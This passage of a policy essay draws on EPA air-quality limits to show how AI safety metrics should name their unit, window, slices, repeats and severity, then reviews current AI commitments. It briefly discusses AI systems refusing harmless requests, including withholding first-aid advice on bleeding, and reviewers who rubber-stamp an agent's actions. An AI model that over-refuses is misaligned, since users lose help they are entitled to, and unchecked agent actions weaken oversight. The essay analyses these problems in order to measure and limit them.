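Town B meets the annual limit because its clean days offset 15 smoky ones. Town C meets both limits despite a week at nearly six times the 24-hour level, because the 98th percentile excludes the worst seven days of the year.

EPA's *Primary National Ambient Air Quality Standard for Sulfur Dioxide* (2010) cites an earlier case in which a federal court accepted this gap. The court reasoned that a limit that allows a few extreme days makes pollution programmes more stable and therefore more effective, and that emergency plans can deal with those days. An AI commitment that allows some bad days should likewise specify what the developer will do when they occur.

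EPA lowered the annual limit from 12 to 9.0 in February 2024 and kept the 24-hour limit at 35. Both were still in place when the agency updated *Particle Pollution Designations for the 2024 Revised Annual PM2.5 NAAQS* on 2 October 2026. The Trump administration asked a federal appeals court to strike down the lower annual limit, but the court unanimously upheld it in June (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and its petition was still pending in November. Another court has given EPA until 6 February 2027 to identify the areas that exceed the limit (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026, *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*).

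### Why sulphur dioxide moved to one hour

Until 2010, EPA's health limits for sulphur dioxide applied to 24-hour and annual averages, but the gas can affect people with asthma within minutes. In experiments where volunteers with asthma breathed 400 to 600 ppb for five to ten minutes while exercising, about 20% to 60% had at least a moderate fall in lung function.

EPA then simulated St. Louis air that barely met the existing limits. It estimated that, at least once a year, about 24% of asthmatic children would breathe a five-minute peak above 400 ppb during exercise, and 73% would breathe one above 200 ppb. The limits allowed these peaks because they applied to averages over longer periods.

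It also mattered whether EPA counted reactions or affected children. An industry group objected that EPA had overestimated the total number of reactions by treating every exposure between 0 and 50 ppb as 25 ppb, although most were lower. EPA agreed and relied instead on the share of children affected at least once a year, which the error hardly changed.

Health and environmental groups wanted a five-minute limit. EPA refused because five-minute peaks vary so much between years and places that areas would keep moving in and out of compliance, disrupting their clean-up plans. The agency's analysis of air measurements suggested that a strict enough one-hour limit would control the shorter peaks too. Some companies and South Dakota's environment department proposed averaging periods of three or eight hours, but EPA found little support for these in the health evidence.

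A one-hour window cannot guarantee protection from short peaks. Five minutes at 900 ppb followed by 55 minutes of clean air averages exactly 75 ppb. EPA's one-hour window works only because pollution rarely follows that pattern. An AI developer who uses an hourly failure rate to control shorter bursts of failures relies on a similar assumption, which attackers can deliberately violate.

EPA also had to choose how many days a year could exceed the level. Industry groups preferred the 98th percentile, which they expected to be more stable. EPA compared ten years of data from 54 sites and found the 99th percentile about equally stable and better at limiting five-minute peaks. In most places, the 99th percentile is the fourth-highest daily maximum of the year, so three days can exceed the level.

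Some groups wanted to permit no exceedances, or only one. EPA preferred to average concentrations over three years, because higher concentrations affect more people with asthma, and affect them more severely. With a limit of 75 ppb, a town with yearly results of 60, 60 and 80 ppb passes with an average of 67, while a town with 60, 60 and 120 fails with an average of 80. Counting the years above 75 would treat the two towns alike, since each has one.

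The one-hour limit replaced the two older ones, and EPA's *Primary National Ambient Air Quality Standard for Sulfur Oxides* (2019) kept it unchanged. For damage to ecosystems, EPA's *Review of the Secondary National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (2024) replaced a three-hour limit of 500 ppb with an annual average of 10 ppb. The new limit is not 50 times as strict, because the windows differ. An appeals court left it in place, according to E&E News' *Trump admin wins defense of Biden-era EPA air rule*. The same gas therefore has a one-hour limit to protect people with asthma and a one-year limit to protect ecosystems.

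### Matching the metric to the harm

The sulphur dioxide limits suggest a general rule: choose the window and the summary according to how the harm happens.

| How the harm happens | What to measure | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Each failure adds about the same amount | The total over a long window | Time lost to mistaken refusals |
| Harm begins above a threshold | Short windows, with a limit on the worst ones | More urgent conversations than human staff can handle |
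| One failure does damage that nobody can undo | Every occurrence, with its severity | An agent sends money to a criminal |

When harm accumulates, timing doesn't matter. If each failure costs c and there are x failures in a window, then

total harm = sum of (c × x) = c × (total failures)

A mean is also enough if the developer publishes the exposure, since multiplying the two gives the total.

A threshold makes timing matter. Suppose that a chatbot passes urgent conversations to counsellors, who can take 60 an hour. On one day, 40 arrive every hour. On another, 30 arrive in each of 20 hours and 90 in each of the other four. Both days have 960 urgent conversations, an average of 40 an hour. On the first day the counsellors answer everyone at once, but on the second day they fall behind by 30 in each busy hour. If these people don't wait, 120 of them get no help. In general, if L is the limit,

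harm in a window = c × (x − L) when x is above L, and zero otherwise

Good results elsewhere don't make up for irreversible harm, so the useful figure is the number of times it occurs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar distinction for banks, sorting an agent's possible actions into twelve classes, largely by how easily people can reverse them. Drafting an email is fully reversible, notifying a customer is hard to reverse, and releasing a wire transfer is irreversible. Changing access permissions is also irreversible, and it creates further risk because it can give the agent new powers.

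### Hard cases

Some harms have more than one of these patterns. A mistaken refusal usually wastes a little time, but refusing to explain how to stop severe bleeding could lead to a death. As with fine particles, a long-run limit on all mistaken refusals and a strict limit on those in emergencies can work better than a single limit.

Harm can also accumulate within one person. People near an air monitor breathe similar air, but each chatbot user has different conversations. If one user's emotional reliance grows over weeks, the total for the whole service can hide this because thousands of casual users offset it. The developer would have to add up each user's exposure and limit the share of users above a set amount.

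Reversibility is not always obvious either. Hsu and colleagues mark it as not applicable for reading data, because reading changes nothing. But their scheme excludes data theft, and a leak of that data can be permanent. The same action can therefore look harmless or irreversible depending on which risks the developer counts.

A zero limit on irreversible harm is also hard to verify. As Rabanser and colleagues note, the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An aircraft maker would need about three billion hours without a catastrophe to show this by testing alone. For the rarest harms, developers have to combine tests with evidence about the system's design, such as software that makes a dangerous action impossible. A zero limit is still useful during operation, because it requires the developer to investigate the first occurrence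 instead of waiting for a rate to rise.

Often nobody knows how the harm happens. The EPA could draw on experiments that measured people's reactions to known doses of a gas, but AI developers have little comparable evidence, and it would be unethical to collect it by deliberately showing dangerous answers to vulnerable people. Until better evidence exists, developers can at least record the time, topic and user group of each failure, so that researchers can later recalculate the metric with a different window. These records need privacy protection, particularly for small groups.

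Another difference is that the law bars EPA from considering the cost of compliance when it sets a health limit. AI developers do have to weigh the drawbacks of refusals, so a limit on harmful answers needs a matching limit on over-refusal.

### What a safety metric should name

An air-quality limit can be brief because the EPA has separate rules for monitors and calculations. AI has few shared rules of this kind, so the definition of a safety metric needs more than four parts.

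| Part | Question it answers | When to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What is counted, and what makes it a failure? | Always |
| Exposure | How many cases are there, and where do they come from? | Always |
| Window | Which period or model version does the result cover? | Always |
| Summary | Is it a mean, a quantile, a floor or a number of permitted exceedances? | Always |
| Threshold | Which result passes? | Always for a commitment |
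| Uncertainty | How large are the sampling and grading errors, and who gets the benefit of the doubt? | Always |
| Slices | Which groups of cases must pass separately? | When risk may differ between groups |
| Repeats | How many times does each case run? | When results vary and users can retry or need consistency |
| Severity | Which failures count for more? | When some failures are much worse than others |

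A developer who leaves out slices, repeats or severity should say so, for example by writing "No breakdown by language", because readers might otherwise miss the limitation.

A benchmark that only ranks models doesn't need a threshold, but it needs the other five essential parts. Its window is the model version and the date of the test. A commitment about a live service needs a period, such as every week, and a rule for when an old result stops being valid. Hsu and colleagues propose giving each result an expiry date and a list of changes that would invalidate it sooner, such as a new model, access to more powerful tools or the removal of an important control.

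How a benchmark should score repeated answers to the same request depends on the use. Where users can keep asking, a request should count as failed if any answer is unsafe. Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, suits an agent that has to do a job correctly every day. When only the average failure rate matters, money is better spent on one answer to each of many requests than on repeated answers to a few.

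### Rewriting "under 1% unsafe responses"

The promise "under 1% unsafe responses" sets a threshold for a summary statistic, but it doesn't specify which responses the developer counts, over what period, or what makes a response unsafe. The developer of a general chatbot could complete it this way.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Unit | One request, which fails if any of its answers breaks the published safety policy |
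| Exposure | 1,400 new requests a week to the public version of the chatbot: 1,000 everyday requests, 200 about self-harm and 200 in Swahili |
| Window | Each calendar week |
| Slices | Everyday, self-harm and Swahili |
| Repeats | Five answers to each request |
| Summary | The share of requests that fail, with a floor for every slice in every week |
| Threshold | Under 5% |
| Uncertainty | Pass if the whole 95% Wilson interval is below 5%, fail if all of it is above 5%, and otherwise retest with new requests; people check the automatic grader's decisions |
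| Severity | Any answer that could directly contribute to a death fails the week and starts an investigation |

The 5% threshold is no stricter on average than the original 1%. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in five is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. The rewrite is more demanding because every slice has to pass every week.

Suppose the developer tests the chatbot for four weeks. Each cell gives the number of failed requests, with the number of unsafe answers in brackets.

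| | Everyday (1,000 requests) | Self-harm (200 requests) | Swahili (200 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 4 (5) | 2 (3) | 2 (2) |
| Week 2 | 5 (6) | 1 (1) | 3 (4) |
| Week 3 | 3 (4) | 24 (60) | 2 (3) |
| Week 4 | 4 (5) | 2 (2) | 1 (1, severe) |

The chatbot gives 1,400 × 5 × 4 = 28,000 answers, of which 96 are unsafe. The share of unsafe responses is

96 ÷ 28,000 = 0.34%

This easily meets the original promise. But in the third week, perhaps because of a faulty update, the failure rate for self-harm requests is

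24 ÷ 200 = 12%

The 95% Wilson interval for this result runs from about 8% to 17%. All of it is above 5%, so the chatbot fails.

Dividing the results by week or by topic alone would not have been enough. In the third week, 29 of all 1,400 requests failed, or 2.1%, which passes. Over the four weeks, 29 of the 800 self-harm requests failed, or 3.6%. The interval for that result reaches just above 5%, so it would lead only to a retest.

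The chatbot also fails in the fourth week. Only one of 200 Swahili requests failed, a rate of 0.5%, but the failure was severe. The failure rate alone would not have made it stand out.

A slice of 200 requests passes with three or fewer failures, fails with 17 or more, and is retested if the number falls in between. A slice with a true failure rate of 1% will need a retest about one week in seven. A slice of 50 requests could never pass on the first attempt, because even with no failures the upper end of its interval would be about 7%.

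The specification still needs a limit on over-refusal, such as declining fewer than 2% of harmless requests in each slice. It also covers only single requests in three slices, so it could miss failures in Hindi or late in a long conversation. A developer with evidence of such problems should add slices for them.

### What current commitments specify

Existing AI rules mostly specify which risks to consider and which incidents to report, and largely leave the choice of metrics to developers.

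| | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | Risks to assess, a duty to define measurable risk tiers, and deadlines for reporting serious incidents | The tests, the tiers and the level of risk that is acceptable |
| California's SB 53 (signed September 2025) | A definition of catastrophic risk, published safety frameworks, and deadlines for reporting incidents | The tests and thresholds in each framework |
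| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Dangerous capability levels, described in words, and the safeguards they call for | Test scores that mark each level, and how often safeguards may fail |
| Agent Reliability Profiles (draft, September 2026) | The unit, the agent's permitted actions, pass-or-fail floors and an expiry date | Numerical levels for the floors |

The EU code is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign must assess four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, but they choose their own risk tiers, so two companies can follow the code and accept different levels of risk. The argument for this flexibility is that tests improve quickly. A test written into the code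 in 2025 might soon be too easy, so the code asks for state-of-the-art evaluations, a requirement that can become stricter as methods improve.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. Because the law relies on disclosure, legislators don't have to choose technical thresholds that they may not understand, and outsiders can compare what companies promise. But a threshold that a company discloses could still be based on one overall average.

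The EU code and California's rules both require reports of individual incidents when the harm is grave. The EU code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the type of incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reporting each incident suits irreversible harm, but neither sets a limit on common failures such as unsafe answers in a particular language.

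OpenAI's framework describes what a model must be able to do to reach "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Before releasing a model with High capability, the company must judge that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A written description lets experts weigh several kinds of evidence, and it is harder to train a model to meet one than to meet a published pass mark. But it also leaves the company to decide, after seeing the results, whether a safeguard that misses 1% of dangerous requests is good enough.

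The proposal from Hsu and colleagues comes closest to a full specification. Mike Hsu, the lead author, used to head the US agency that supervises national banks. In guidance issued in April 2026, US bank regulators excluded AI agents from the usual rules for managing model risk, so banks have no shared way to describe how reliable their agents are.

A profile covers one deployment, meaning a particular model with its tools, permissions and controls. It specifies how independently the agent works, where it may operate, what it may and may not do, and what contains it. The profile reports results separately instead of combining them into one score, and the bank can't issue it if the deployment fails a safety floor, "even when average task performance is high". It also records whether each piece of evidence comes from a measurement, a document or a named person's statement.

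Some of these requirements check whether a safeguard works in practice. If a bank says a person approves every important action, the approval log has to show that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject proposals. If they accept everything by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous than the bank claimed. Hsu and colleagues suggest testing reviewers by occasionally inserting incorrect but harmless proposals and measuring how often they catch them.

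Separate profiles can still miss a shared fault. If a bank builds hundreds of agents on one platform, a compromised tool can affect all of them without appearing in any agent's profile. The draft therefore gives the platform its own profile, with strict limits on what any agent built on it can do. One breach cancels the profile of every agent that relies on those limits.

The minimum requirements for a profile don't set a common failure rate or number of repeats. Hsu and colleagues identify 52 possible uses in finance, and no single number could suit both an agent that summarises earnings calls and one that blocks bank cards. Banks also choose their own controls, subject to their regulators. This makes the scheme adaptable, but two agents can both pass even if one faced a much stricter minimum standard. Only an optional benchmark, in which an independent assessor tests agents in a shared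 environment, would make their results comparable.

The Clean Air Act also doesn't specify its numbers, but it has a public agency, the EPA, choose them, and companies and citizens can challenge the agency's decisions in court. The AI instruments mostly leave the choice to the developer. The EPA also had thousands of studies to consult. Its process is slow, however. States probably won't have to meet the 2024 limit on fine particles before 2032, while AI developers release new models every few months.

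Regulators could instead let developers choose the numbers but require them to specify every part of a metric and publish it before testing. A developer that changes its metric could report results under both the old and new versions for one release, so that readers can tell whether the model became safer or the test became easier. Small developers might need simpler requirements, similar to the exemptions that GHG Protocol has proposed for hourly matching of electricity.
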